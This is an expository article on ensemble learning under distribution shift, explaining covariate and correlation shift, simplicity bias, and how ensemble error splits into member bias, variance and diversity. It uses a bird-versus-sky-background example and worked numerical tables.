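# Bias and diversity in collections of models: when more varied models help on out-of-distribution data

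## What bias, diversity and distribution shift mean for a collection of models

A collection of models is a set of models trained for the same task, usually on the same data. The members may differ only in their random seed, or their builders may make them differ on purpose by changing the settings or architecture or by penalizing similarity. Some builders combine the members' predictions, usually by averaging, which makes the collection an ensemble. Others train many candidates and keep one. Both approaches need members that differ in useful ways, and the differences matter most on data unlike the training data.

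In one example, a model has to decide whether a photograph shows a bird. Photographers tend to catch birds from below, so every bird in the training set has a blue sky behind it, while the photographs without birds show streets, kitchens and lawns. The model can sort these photographs by the outline of the bird or by the blue background, and it gets the same score either way. *Evading the Simplicity Bias* (Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues, 2021) takes this case from a real image dataset and points out that nothing in the data favours one rule over the other. The same photographs and labels could equally be used to teach a model to spot blue backgrounds.

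### Familiar data and two kinds of shift

Data are in-distribution (ID) when they come from the same distribution as the training data. For the bird task, ID data would be more photographs from the same photographers with the same habits. The usual test set is ID because researchers set aside a random part of the data they collected. Data from any other distribution are out-of-distribution (OOD). Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) stress in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* that ID tests cannot distinguish between two rules that both work on ID data, however large the test set is. To find out whether a model uses the outline or the sky, researchers need photographs in which the two indicate different labels.

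Under covariate shift, the inputs change but the correct labelling rule does not. Suppose the new photographs were taken at dusk, when the sky is orange. No training photograph had an orange sky, but a gull at dusk is still a bird. A model that relies on outlines can work as before. A model that relies on blue was not trained on orange skies, so its output on these photographs is more or less arbitrary.

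Correlation shift is a change in the relation between a feature and the label. Suppose the new photographs show birds on lawns and aircraft in blue skies. Blue and green both appeared in the training photographs, but blue no longer goes with "bird". A model that relies on blue will label the aircraft as birds and miss the birds on the lawns, probably with high confidence.

*Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ramé, Kirchmeyer and colleagues, 2022) defines covariate shift as $p_S(X) \neq p_T(X)$ and correlation shift as $p_S(Y \mid X) \neq p_T(Y \mid X)$, where $X$ is the input, $Y$ is the label, and $p_S$ and $p_T$ are the training and test distributions. If $X$ is the whole photograph, the birds on the lawn are an example of covariate shift, because the mix of photographs has changed but the correct label for each photograph has not. The relation that has changed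 is the one between the label and a single feature, here the background.

Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, define the shifts at the level of features for this reason. In their account a fixed rule assigns the label from certain features (the outline), and that rule holds in training and test data alike. All the trouble comes from the remaining features, such as the background. Some of their values occur in only one of the two datasets, as the orange sky does. Call this set $\mathcal{S}$. Other values occur in both datasets, and some of these have a different link to the label in each, as blue does. Call the set of shared values $\mathcal{T}$. With $p$ for training and $q$ for test, the sizes of the two shifts are

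$$D_{\text{covariate}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\int_{\mathcal{S}} |p(z)-q(z)|\,dz$$

$$D_{\text{correlation}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\int_{\mathcal{T}} \sqrt{p(z)\,q(z)}\,\sum_y |p(y\mid z)-q(y\mid z)|\,dz$$

Both lie between 0 and 1. The square root keeps features that hardly ever appear in one of the datasets from counting for much. (Ye and colleagues call the first quantity "diversity shift", a name that has nothing to do with diversity among models.)

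The shifts in the bird example have simple values if half of the photographs in each dataset show birds. If a fifth of the test photographs have an orange sky and nothing else changes, the covariate shift is 0.1 and the correlation shift is 0. If half of the birds and half of everything else appear against blue instead, the correlation shift is 0.5. It reaches 1 if the relation reverses completely, so that only the photographs without birds have blue skies.

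*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) introduced a version of this example that models can be trained on. The dataset, Waterbirds, consists of bird photographs set against new backgrounds of land or water, and the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. According to *Just Train Twice* (2021), 95% of the birds of each kind have the matching background in training, while the test set splits each kind evenly between land and water. A model that used only the background would therefore be right on 95% of ID photographs and half of the test photographs. The 5% of exceptions give some evidence that the label depends on the bird rather than the background. *AIM* (2025) describes a harsher version with no exceptions in training, as in the blue sky example.

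### Two meanings of "bias"

Statistical bias is the error in the average prediction over all runs of a training procedure, where each run uses a fresh sample of data and fresh random numbers. If $\bar f(x)$ is the average output for a photograph $x$ with the correct label $y$, the statistical bias is $y - \bar f(x)$, the form that Ramé and colleagues use. The variance is the spread of single runs around $\bar f(x)$.

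Inductive bias, by contrast, is a learning procedure's preference for some solutions over others that fit the training data equally well. Geirhos and colleagues describe it as all the assumptions built into a model, including the choice of architecture. It is not a defect, because training data never determine the output for a new photograph, and a procedure needs some preference to give an output at all. A known theorem shows that no preference is best for every task. In the bird task, a tendency to settle on blue rather than on outlines is an inductive bias.

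Both senses of bias apply to a deliberately biased member, which is a model that its builder has steered towards particular features. Steering changes the inductive bias by definition, but its effect on the statistical bias depends on the test data. The following example compares three idealised procedures on a photograph of a bird on a lawn, where the correct output is 1 and 0 means "no bird".

| Procedure | Average output | Statistical bias | Variance |
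| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Steers every member towards blue | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Steers every member towards outlines | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Picks blue or outlines at random for each member | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

On an ID photograph of a bird against blue sky, all three procedures have zero statistical bias, so the difference between them does not show up on ID data. The last row also shows that statistical bias is a property of a procedure, not of a single trained model. Each member of that collection has a strong inductive bias, but because the members' biases differ, part of the resulting error counts as variance. This distinction matters because averaging reduces variance but leaves statistical bias unchanged.

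### Why many models end up on the same rule

A spurious feature, or shortcut, is a feature that predicts the label in training but not after the shift, such as the blue sky behind a bird. Geirhos and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a classifier recognises cows by the grass around them and fails on a cow at the beach. Whether a feature is a shortcut depends on what people want the model to do. If the task were to find blue backgrounds, the bird's outline would be the shortcut.

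Standard neural-network training tends to rely on the simplest predictive features, an inductive bias called simplicity bias. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly et al., 2020) defines a feature's simplicity as the smallest number of linear pieces in a decision boundary that gets the best accuracy the feature allows. For example, a threshold on the total amount of blue in a photograph takes one linear piece. A boundary based on a bird's outline needs many more, because the bird can appear anywhere in the frame, at any size and in any pose.

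Simplicity bias is often useful, and many researchers credit it for neural networks' ability to generalise at all. It would help here too if the outline were simpler than the sky. It does harm when the shortcut is the simpler feature. The 2021 paper by Teney and colleagues argues that this becomes more likely as tasks get harder, because a harder task leaves more room for patterns that are simpler than the task itself.

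The source of the bias is less settled. The same paper attributed it in part to stochastic gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a network in small steps on random batches of examples. Some of the same researchers have since moved away from that view. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (Teney, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) traces the bias to the architecture, especially the activation function (the nonlinear function each unit applies), so a designer can change the bias.

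*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar, 2026) treats learning as data compression, in which a more complex feature is worth using only when there is enough data for its better fit to outweigh its longer description. On this account, more photographs of the same sort would never make a learner switch from the blue sky to the outline, because the outline fits them no better.

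Much of this work refers to "features", but the term has no agreed definition for natural images. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) note in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that earlier demonstrations of extreme simplicity bias used partly artificial datasets, where features are easier to define.

Simplicity bias concerns which solution training finds when several are possible. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training pipeline underspecified when it could return many models that do about equally well on held-out ID data. These models may differ sharply after a shift, and the pipeline provides no way to tell which of them it has returned. The bird task with perfect blue skies is underspecified in this sense.

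D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a structural conflict, in which the shortcut carries information that the intended features lack. Their example is the surgical ink that doctors put around skin lesions they already judge to be cancerous. The ink reflects the doctor's judgement, so the most accurate model on ID data has to use it, even though new patients' lesions will have no ink. The bird task becomes a structural conflict if some of the birds are distant specks with no readable outline and can be identified only by the sky. Making a model robust by having it ignore the sky then necessarily lowers its ID accuracy, whereas it need not do so in a purely underspecified task.

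Training the same network with ten random seeds is unlikely to yield a fair sample of the available rules. A seed fixes the initial parameters and the order of the training examples but does not change the data, objective or architecture, so changing it is unlikely to make a network learn a rule that training normally passes over. *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026) makes this argument for a computationally efficient kind of ensemble, in which several small classifiers share one frozen feature extractor. Because the classifiers receive the same representation, labels and objective, they can end up with similar decision functions even though their parameters differ.

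Researchers disagree about how far this holds for full networks. Shah and colleagues report that, on datasets they constructed, ensembles of independently trained models still rely only on the simplest feature. The 2021 paper by Teney and colleagues builds on that result and goes further, claiming that seeds, settings and architectures have no effect on simplicity bias. If the 2025 work on activation functions is right, that claim is too strong about architectures. D'Amour and colleagues, however, argue that pipelines that differ only in the seed can produce models with different shortcuts.

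These claims are probably compatible. Every run will learn a feature that is much simpler than the rest, but when several are about equally simple, chance can decide between them. Some bird classifiers might rely on the colour of the sky and others on its smooth texture. An ensemble of them would gain something from the variety, but every member would still fail on a bird in a hedge. Different seeds may therefore produce members that use different shortcuts, but none that uses the bird's outline. To get one that does, builders can add a term to the training objective that forces members to differ.

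### Averaging the members or selecting one

Averaging is meant to cancel errors. Suppose ten models all rely on outlines, and each is wrong on a different tenth of the photographs. Nine models are then right on every photograph, so a majority vote, which is a simple method similar to averaging, is always right. Selection doesn't help here, because each model is right on only 90% of the photographs.

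Now suppose that nine members rely on blue and one on outlines. For a bird on a lawn, the nine each give a probability of 0.1 for "bird" and the other gives 0.9. The average is 0.18, so the ensemble misses the bird. Selection succeeds however bad the nine are, provided that someone can identify the one good member.

Diversity helps the two uses for different reasons. Averaging needs members that are mostly right and make their mistakes on different inputs. This is usually measured by predictive diversity, the gap between the members' average loss and the ensemble's loss, and for common losses an exact formula links the three quantities. Weight averaging combines the members' parameters instead of their predictions. It yields a single network that takes no more compute to run than one member, but it works only if the parameters are compatible enough to average.

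Selection works only if the collection contains at least one robust member and its builders can find it. They can't find it by ID accuracy, because the blue-sky models score just as well on ID photographs. They need side information, meaning anything beyond the labelled training examples that helps to tell a robust model from one that uses a shortcut. A few labelled photographs of birds on lawns would be enough, or an expert could inspect which parts of the image drive each member's output. Teney and colleagues argue that OOD generalisation always requires such extra information, and that the advantage of a collection is that the information isn't needed until after training.

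Either use can reduce accuracy on familiar data. A member trained not to use the blue sky has to rely on outlines, so it will miss distant birds that the sky would have given away. That loss brings no benefit if the photographs never change, but if birds start to appear on lawns, the same member may be the only useful one. Even then, the other members could outweigh it in an average over the whole collection. Builders of a collection need to know how much ID accuracy they lose by adding diversity, and under which shifts the diversity improves accuracy enough to make up for that loss.

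## How ensemble error splits into member error and diversity

Making an ensemble more diverse usually makes its members less accurate on average, so the ensemble improves only if the added diversity reduces its error by more than the members' lower accuracy increases it. For several common losses, an exact equation relates ensemble error to average member error and diversity. The simplest of these losses is squared error, which is $(q-y)^2$ for a prediction $q$ and a target $y$.

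### The ambiguity decomposition

Suppose $m$ models each estimate how many birds are in a photograph of a flock. Model $i$ predicts $q_i$, the true number is $y$, and the ensemble predicts the average, $\bar q = \frac{1}{m}\sum_i q_i$. Each member's error is its deviation from the ensemble plus the ensemble's own error:

$$q_i - y = (q_i - \bar q) + (\bar q - y)$$

Squaring both sides and averaging over the members gives

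$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_i (q_i-y)^2 = \frac{1}{m}\sum_i (q_i-\bar q)^2 + (\bar q-y)^2 + 2(\bar q-y)\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_i (q_i-\bar q)$$

The last term is zero because deviations from an average cancel out. Moving the ensemble's error to one side leaves

$$(\bar q-y)^2 = \frac{1}{m}\sum_i (q_i-y)^2 - \frac{1}{m}\sum_i (q_i-\bar q)^2$$

The ensemble's error equals the average member's error minus the members' spread around the ensemble. In *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, Krogh and Vedelsby (1995) call this spread the ambiguity, so the equation is known as the ambiguity decomposition. It also holds for a weighted average if the weights sum to one and the same weights apply to every term.

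Here are two pairs of predictions for a photograph of 10 birds:

| Predictions | Member errors | Average member error | Ambiguity | Ensemble prediction | Ensemble error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 and 14 | 4 and 16 | 10 | 9 | 11 | 1 |
| 12 and 14 | 4 and 16 | 10 | 1 | 13 | 9 |

Each member has the same error in both rows. When one undercounts and the other overcounts, the ensemble has a lower error than either. When both overcount, the ensemble's error of 9 is slightly below the members' average of 10 but more than double the better member's error of 4. Averaging guarantees an error no higher than the members' average, but the error can still be higher than the best member's.

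The identity holds for each input, wherever it came from, so it also holds on average over any test distribution, ID or OOD. But it can't be used to predict how large the member error or diversity will be on a new distribution.

Builders can measure ambiguity without knowing $y$, so they can do so on unlabelled photographs, including OOD ones. Since the ensemble's error can't be negative, the ambiguity is a lower bound on the average member's error. If the members disagree strongly about a photograph, some of them must have large errors. Krogh and Vedelsby used ambiguity to choose training examples. At each step they drew 800 random inputs and asked for the correct output only for the one with the highest ambiguity. Their ensemble learned a simple test function better this way than from random examples.

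An ensemble with low ambiguity can still have high error. If ten bird classifiers all rely on blue sky, they might all output 0 for a bird on a lawn. The ambiguity is then 0 and the squared error is 1, the largest it can be.

In the same paper, Krogh and Vedelsby made an early attempt to trade member accuracy for diversity. They trained five small networks on 200 examples, withholding a different 40 from each network. Each member had less to learn from, but the members differed more. The two effects roughly cancelled, and in other set-ups the ensemble's error rose or fell depending on the details. *Learning with ensembles*, by Sollich and Krogh, found a clearer gain in a model simple enough to solve exactly. It showed that a large ensemble of linear models performs better when its members over-fit, meaning that they fit the noise in their training data. Over-fitting adds variance to each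 member, but averaging over many members can remove much of it.

### The errors that members share

Ambiguity describes one particular set of trained models. To know what to expect from a training procedure, builders need the average over all its possible runs. Ueda and Nakano (1996), in *Generalization error of ensemble estimators*, expressed the expected error through bias, variance and covariance. Leaving out noise in the labels, which adds a constant, their formula is

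$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\bar q-y)^2\big] = \big(\mathbb{E}[\bar q]-y\big)^2 + \frac{1}{m}\,\overline{\text{var}} + \Big(1-\frac{1}{m}\Big)\,\overline{\text{cov}}$$

The first term is the square of the ensemble's statistical bias, $\overline{\text{var}}$ is the members' average variance, and $\overline{\text{cov}}$ is the average covariance between two different members. Covariance is positive when two members tend to differ from their average predictions in the same direction on the same run. This often happens when members share a training set, because an unusual sample of photographs skews all their predictions. The weights arise because the variance of an average of $m$ predictions is the sum of $m$ variances and $m(m-1)$ covariances, each divided by $m^2$.

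For example, suppose every member has a variance of 1 and every pair has a covariance of 0.6. Two members have a combined variance of $0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8$, and ten members have $0.1 + 0.54 = 0.64$. Adding more members cannot bring it below 0.6. *Bias, Variance and the Combination of Least Squares Estimators* argues for training members on data that are as independent as possible, because the contribution of the individual variances shrinks as the ensemble grows, while that of the covariances remains unless they are very small.

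Lower covariance is only useful if it doesn't increase the bias and variance terms too much. *Managing Diversity in Regression Ensembles* (Brown, Wyatt and Tiňo, 2005) therefore describes the best level of diversity as a trade-off between bias, variance and covariance.

### Diversity as a term in the expected error

The covariance formula relies on squared error and a plain average. Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, derived an alternative that extends to other losses. Let $\mu_i$ be member $i$'s average prediction over all runs. For squared error, their result follows from taking the expectation of the ambiguity decomposition and splitting each member's error into squared bias and variance:

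$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\bar q-y)^2\big] = \underbrace{\frac{1}{m}\sum_i(\mu_i-y)^2}_{\text{average squared bias}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{m}\sum_i\mathbb{E}\big[(q_i-\mu_i)^2\big]}_{\text{average variance}} - \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{m}\sum_i(q_i-\bar q)^2\Big]}_{\text{diversity}}$$

Diversity here is the expected ambiguity. Unlike covariance, it is never negative, and it always counts in the ensemble's favour.

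For a bird on a lawn, the procedure that picks blue or outlines at random for each member has a squared bias of 0.25 and a variance of 0.25. Two members differ half the time, and when they do, the ambiguity is 0.25. The diversity is therefore 0.125, and the expected ensemble error is $0.25 + 0.25 - 0.125 = 0.375$. With ten members, the diversity rises to 0.225 and the error falls to 0.275.

This ensemble's error can't fall below 0.25. Wood and colleagues prove that when all members come from the same procedure, diversity never exceeds the average variance, so the squared bias always remains.

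The result is different if the builders use two procedures, one that always produces a member relying on blue and another that always produces one relying on outlines. Neither procedure has any variance, and their squared biases are 1 and 0, which average 0.5. The ensemble always outputs 0.5, so its squared bias is 0.25. Averaging reduces the statistical bias relative to the average member only because the two procedures have different biases. Wood and colleagues call the size of this reduction the disparity. Averaging doesn't help someone who can identify the outline model, because that model has zero error.

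In their 2023 experiments, the same researchers estimated all the terms from repeated training runs. In one experiment, they predicted California house prices with decision trees, which make predictions through a series of yes-or-no questions. They trained each tree on a random resample of the data, a method called bagging. As they added trees, the average bias and variance stayed constant, so all of the improvement came from diversity. When they kept the number of trees at ten and made the trees deeper, all three terms changed.

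Another experiment compared networks with 20 and 100 hidden units on images of handwritten digits. The smaller networks were more diverse, but the larger ones formed a better ensemble because their bias and variance were much lower.

These results also explain why studies can find very different correlations between diversity and accuracy. Wood and colleagues compared diversity with the ensemble's improvement over its average member. The squared correlation was above 0.99 when only the number of members varied, and about 0.59 when the depth of the trees varied. Even a near-perfect correlation is weak evidence for making members more different if doing so makes them less accurate. More diversity reduces the error only if bias and variance stay the same, so Wood and colleagues conclude that builders should manage diversity rather than maximise it.

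### Probabilities and the Jensen gap

Most classifiers output a probability for each class. The usual training loss is cross-entropy, $-\ln q^{(y)}$, where $q^{(y)}$ is the probability of the correct class. Wood and colleagues prove a decomposition of the same form for it:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\ln \bar q^{(y)}\big] = \frac{1}{m}\sum_i -\ln \mu_i^{(y)} + \frac{1}{m}\sum_i\mathbb{E}\big[K(\mu_i\,\|\,q_i)\big] - \mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{m}\sum_i K(\bar q\,\|\,q_i)\Big]$$

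The terms are again average bias, average variance and diversity. $K$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

This version requires a different way of combining the members. For each class, the ensemble multiplies the members' probabilities, takes the $m$-th root, and divides by the total over all classes, $Z$, so that the results sum to one. This is the normalised geometric mean, and $\mu_i$ is the corresponding mean over training runs. In a neural network it amounts to averaging the logits, the raw scores that the network converts into probabilities. For any one set of members, taking logarithms gives

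$$-\ln \bar q^{(y)} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_i -\ln q_i^{(y)} - (-\ln Z)$$

The ensemble's advantage over its average member is $-\ln Z$. Since $Z$ sums over all classes, the advantage is the same whichever class is correct.

Many ensembles average the members' probabilities. Wood and colleagues show that the ensemble's loss is still never higher than the members' average loss, but the difference then depends on the label. In the following example, two members give "bird" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4.

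| Combination | Ensemble's probability of "bird" | Advantage if there is a bird | Advantage if there is none |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normalised geometric mean | 0.71 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Average of probabilities | 0.65 | 0.08 | 0.36 |

Averaging the probabilities helps most when the confident member is wrong. The geometric mean has a tidier decomposition but doesn't always predict better. Wood and colleagues cite earlier work in which it did better or worse than the plain average, depending on the circumstances.

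Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023), in *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, use a definition that covers any strictly convex loss $\ell$:

$$\text{Jensen gap} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_i \ell(q_i,y) - \ell(\bar q,y), \qquad \bar q=\frac{1}{m}\sum_i q_i$$

A convex loss curves upwards, so the loss of the average prediction is never higher than the average of the members' losses. This is Jensen's inequality, and the difference between the two is the Jensen gap. The gap equals the ambiguity for squared error and the advantage in the bottom row of the table for cross-entropy. Abe and colleagues use it as their measure of predictive diversity. For cross-entropy, builders need labels to compute the gap, so they can't measure it on unlabelled OOD data.

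By definition, an ensemble's loss is its average member loss minus its Jensen gap, so explaining an ensemble's success by its Jensen gap alone is circular. Whether a method helps depends on how much average member loss it adds for each unit of diversity. If a training penalty raises the gap by 0.10 and the average member loss by 0.05, the ensemble's loss falls by 0.05. If the penalty instead raises member loss by 0.15 for the same gain in diversity, the ensemble's loss rises by 0.05. Abe and colleagues usually found that ensemble loss rose when they forced large networks to differ.

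### Good and bad diversity in a majority vote

People often care about whether a classifier picks the right class, not about its exact probabilities. They measure this with 0/1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. This loss isn't convex, so an ensemble is no longer guaranteed to do at least as well as its average member.

Suppose three members vote "bird", "bird" and "no bird". If there is a bird, the average member error is 1/3 and the majority's error is 0, so voting reduces the error by 1/3. If there is no bird, the average member error is 2/3 and the majority's error is 1, so voting increases it by 1/3. The votes are the same in both cases, so no formula that uses only the votes can give the effect of disagreement. Changing the combination rule doesn't help, because an ensemble that sided with the minority would do worse than its average member if there is a bird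 and better if there is none. Wood and colleagues prove that, for 0/1 loss, no combination rule allows a formula for this effect that doesn't use the true label.

For two classes and an odd number of members, Brown and Kuncheva (2010), in *“Good” and “Bad” Diversity in Majority Vote Ensembles*, derive an exact equation that does use the labels:

$$E_{\text{vote}} = E_{\text{member}} - \text{good diversity} + \text{bad diversity}$$

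Here $E_{\text{vote}}$ is the majority vote's error rate and $E_{\text{member}}$ is the average member's. Good diversity is the share of all votes that are wrong but outvoted by a correct majority, and bad diversity is the share that are correct but outvoted by a wrong majority. A correct vote is wasted if the majority is wrong despite it or would be right without it.

Brown and Kuncheva show how much good and bad diversity can change a majority vote's error rate, using three classifiers that are each right 60% of the time. In the best case, exactly two are right on 90% of the inputs and none is right on the remaining 10%. Good diversity is then 0.3, bad diversity is 0, and the vote's error rate is $0.4 - 0.3 = 0.1$. In the worst case, all three are right on 40% of the inputs and exactly one is right on the remaining 60%. Good diversity is then 0, bad diversity is 0.2, and the error rate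 is $0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6$. If the classifiers' errors were independent, the vote would be wrong 35.2% of the time.

Their simulation also illustrates the trade-off between diversity and member accuracy. They split a checkerboard pattern with random straight lines, each serving as a classifier slightly better than chance. Ensembles drawn from these lines improved more on their members than ensembles drawn from a pool of the most accurate lines, but still had a higher error rate because their members were less accurate to begin with.

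Before this work, researchers had proposed many measures of disagreement between classifiers. Kuncheva and Whitaker (2003) studied ten of them in *Measures of Diversity in Classifier Ensembles* and found none clearly better than the others at predicting an ensemble's accuracy. One possible reason, illustrated by the vote among three bird classifiers, is that the same amount of disagreement can help or hurt, depending on whether the majority is right.

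A shift can turn good diversity into bad, as in the earlier collection of nine blue-sky members and one outline member. If only the outline member misses a distant bird against blue sky, its wrong vote is good diversity, because the other nine outvote it. For a bird on a lawn, the outline member is right but the other nine still outvote it, so its correct vote is bad diversity. Voting then raises the error from the members' average of 0.9 to 1.

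Diversity looks more helpful on the same photograph when error is measured by cross-entropy. With the same probabilities as before (0.1 from each of the nine other members, 0.9 from the outline member), the average member loss is 2.08 and the loss of the averaged probability is 1.71. Diversity has lowered the loss by 0.37, but the ensemble still labels the photograph "no bird". An OOD experiment that reports only the loss can therefore show a benefit from diversity that does not appear in the accuracy.

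### When a worse second model helps

Suppose a builder already has one good model and is considering whether to average it with a second that is less accurate but different. For squared error, the answer depends on two numbers. Let $e_1$ and $e_2$ be the models' errors on a random test input, and let $s_1 = \sqrt{\mathbb{E}[e_1^2]}$ and $s_2 = \sqrt{\mathbb{E}[e_2^2]}$ be their root-mean-square errors. Then define

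$$k = \frac{s_2}{s_1}, \qquad r = \frac{\mathbb{E}[e_1e_2]}{s_1s_2}$$

The ratio $k$ is above 1 if the second model is worse. The uncentred correlation of the errors, $r$, includes any constant error, which ordinary correlation ignores. Two models that both overcount every flock by about five birds have an $r$ close to 1, even if the small remaining errors are unrelated. $r$ is the right measure here because averaging can't remove an error both models share.

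The squared error of the equal-weight average is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\frac{e_1+e_2}{2}\Big)^2\Big] = s_1^2\,\frac{1+k^2+2rk}{4}$$

This is below $s_1^2$, the first model's squared error, exactly when

$$k^2 + 2rk < 3$$

If the models are equally accurate ($k=1$), averaging helps unless their errors are identical. If their errors are uncorrelated ($r=0$), the second model can have a root-mean-square error up to 73% higher than the first model's and still help. At $r=0.5$ the limit is 30%, and at $r=0.9$ it is 5%.

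The builder could also give the second model a smaller weight. With weight $w$ on the second model and $1-w$ on the first, the squared error is

$$s_1^2\big[(1-w)^2 + w^2k^2 + 2w(1-w)rk\big]$$

At $w=0$ the slope of this expression is $2s_1^2(rk-1)$. If $rk<1$, the error falls as the builder starts to add weight, so some positive weight helps. If $rk\ge 1$, it rises from the start, and because the curve is a parabola that opens upwards, it keeps rising. The best choice is then to leave the second model out. Krogh and Vedelsby reach the same conclusion for ensembles of any size: a member can be so inaccurate, or so correlated with the others, that its best weight is zero. When $rk<1$, the best weight is

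$$w^* = \frac{1-rk}{1+k^2-2rk}$$

The following numbers are invented. The first bird classifier uses both the sky and the outline, and the second is trained to ignore the sky. On familiar photographs, the second is clearly worse, and both often misclassify the same blurred or distant birds. On shifted photographs, relying on the sky causes the first model to make errors, so the two are closer in accuracy and make mostly different mistakes. The table gives squared errors as multiples of the first model's squared error on the same data.

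| | ID | OOD |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Error ratio $k$ | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| Correlation $r$ | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Average member error | 1.48 | 1.11 |
| Ambiguity | 0.11 | 0.50 |
| Error of the equal-weight average | 1.37 | 0.61 |
| Best weight for the second model | 0 | 0.45 |

Adding the second model to the first raises the squared error by 37% on in-distribution (ID) data but lowers it by 39% on out-of-distribution (OOD) data, even though the second model is still the worse of the two there. Someone who chose the weights on ID validation data would give the second model a weight of zero and lose the whole OOD benefit.

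Whether the ensemble has a lower total error than the first model depends on how often shifted photographs appear and how badly the first model does on them. Suppose the first model's squared error is 1 on familiar photographs and 5 on shifted ones. The ensemble's error is then 0.37 higher on familiar photographs and 1.96 lower on shifted ones, so its total error is lower when more than about 16% of the photographs are shifted.

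This result depends on the assumed OOD values of $k$ and $r$, which the ID values don't determine. Suppose the second model had learned to rely on the smooth texture of the sky, and $k$ and $r$ were the same as before on familiar photographs. A bird on a lawn would then mislead both models, and the correlation of their OOD errors might be 0.95. If $k$ were still 1.1, averaging the two models' predictions would give 1.08 times the first model's squared error, and no positive weight on the second model would reduce the error below the first model's. The decomposition is exact in both cases, but a builder with only ID data could not tell which case applied.

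## Which parts of the error grow under which shift

Averaging reduces variance but cannot remove an error that all members share, so its benefit depends on which of the two a shift increases. Ramé and colleagues argue that correlation shift mainly increases statistical bias and covariate shift mainly increases variance. If so, averaging should help against covariate shift and do little against correlation shift. Their theorems support this with some exceptions, which matter for collections deliberately made diverse.

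### The four terms

The theory concerns $M$ members from identically distributed training runs, meaning that every run draws its data, settings and random numbers in the same way. For squared error, the expected error of their weight average on the test distribution $p_T$ is

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim p_T}\Big[\text{bias}^2(x,y) + \frac{1}{M}\,\text{var}(x) + \frac{M-1}{M}\,\text{cov}(x)\Big] + O(\bar\Delta^2)$$

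The first three terms are the squared bias, variance and covariance of Ueda and Nakano's formula, here averaged over shifted data.

The fourth term, called locality, arises because weight averaging combines parameters rather than predictions. Let $\bar\theta$ be the average of the members' parameters and $\Delta_m$ the difference between member $m$'s parameters and $\bar\theta$. Close to $\bar\theta$, the member's prediction is

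$$f(x,\theta_m) = f(x,\bar\theta) + \nabla f(x,\bar\theta)^\top \Delta_m + O(\|\Delta_m\|^2)$$

The middle term averages to zero over all members because the differences $\Delta_m$ sum to zero. The weight-averaged network's predictions therefore differ only slightly from the ensemble's, by an amount that depends on the squared distance between the parameters. The quantity $\bar\Delta^2$ is the expected square of the largest such distance. An ensemble that averages predictions has no locality term.

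Members need to predict differently to have low covariance, but locality requires their parameters to stay close together. Ramé and colleagues handle this tension by fine-tuning all members from one pre-trained network.

A single member's expected error is its squared bias plus its variance. Leaving out locality, averaging therefore reduces the expected error by

$$\frac{M-1}{M}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\text{var}(x)-\text{cov}(x)\big]$$

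Averaging the members never increases the expected error, because the covariance of two identically distributed members cannot exceed their variance. It can reduce the error by at most the variance, so the ensemble's error is never lower than the squared bias. The invented numbers below show how much this matters for an ensemble of ten.

| | Mostly variance | Mostly bias |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Squared bias | 0.02 | 0.10 |
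| Variance | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Covariance | 0.03 | 0.006 |
| Error of a single model | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Error of the ensemble of ten | 0.057 | 0.107 |

In the first case, the ensemble's error is $0.02 + 0.01 + 0.027 = 0.057$, less than half of a single model's. In the second, it is $0.10 + 0.002 + 0.0054$, or about 0.107, only a tenth lower than a single model's. The members are equally correlated in both cases, with a covariance that is 30% of the variance, and averaging removes 63% of the variance each time, but the second case has little variance to remove. Making its members more diverse would hardly help. With a covariance of zero, its error would still be 0.102, compared with 0.03 in the first case. A single model has an OOD error of 0.12 in both cases, so that error alone isn't enough to tell them apart.

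### What increases the bias

Let $f_S$ be the rule that gives the correct label in the training distribution, $f_T$ the rule in the test distribution, and $\bar f_S$ the average prediction over all training runs. Proposition 2 of Ramé and colleagues splits the squared bias on test data into two parts, plus a small remainder:

$$\mathbb{E}_{p_T}[\text{bias}^2] = \underbrace{\int_{\text{shared inputs}} (f_T-f_S)^2\,p_T\,dx}_{\text{correlation shift}} + \underbrace{\int_{\text{new inputs}} (f_T-\bar f_S)^2\,p_T\,dx}_{\text{support mismatch}} + O(\epsilon)$$

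Shared inputs can occur in both the training and test distributions, while new inputs can occur only in the test distribution. The proposition assumes that labels contain no noise, that $f_T$ and $f_S$ differ by a bounded amount, and that the ID bias is small, meaning that $\bar f_S$ is within $\epsilon$ of $f_S$ on every input that can occur in training.

The first part of the error is the same for all models that have learned the training rule. If a photograph has one label in the training data and another in the test data, a model that learned the training label will be wrong on the test. The second part depends on the particular models, because the training data do not determine what they predict on new inputs.

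This definition compares whole photographs, so the bird task with perfect blue skies has no correlation shift, and all the bias comes from support mismatch. Ramé and colleagues suggest analysing features instead, as Ye and colleagues do.

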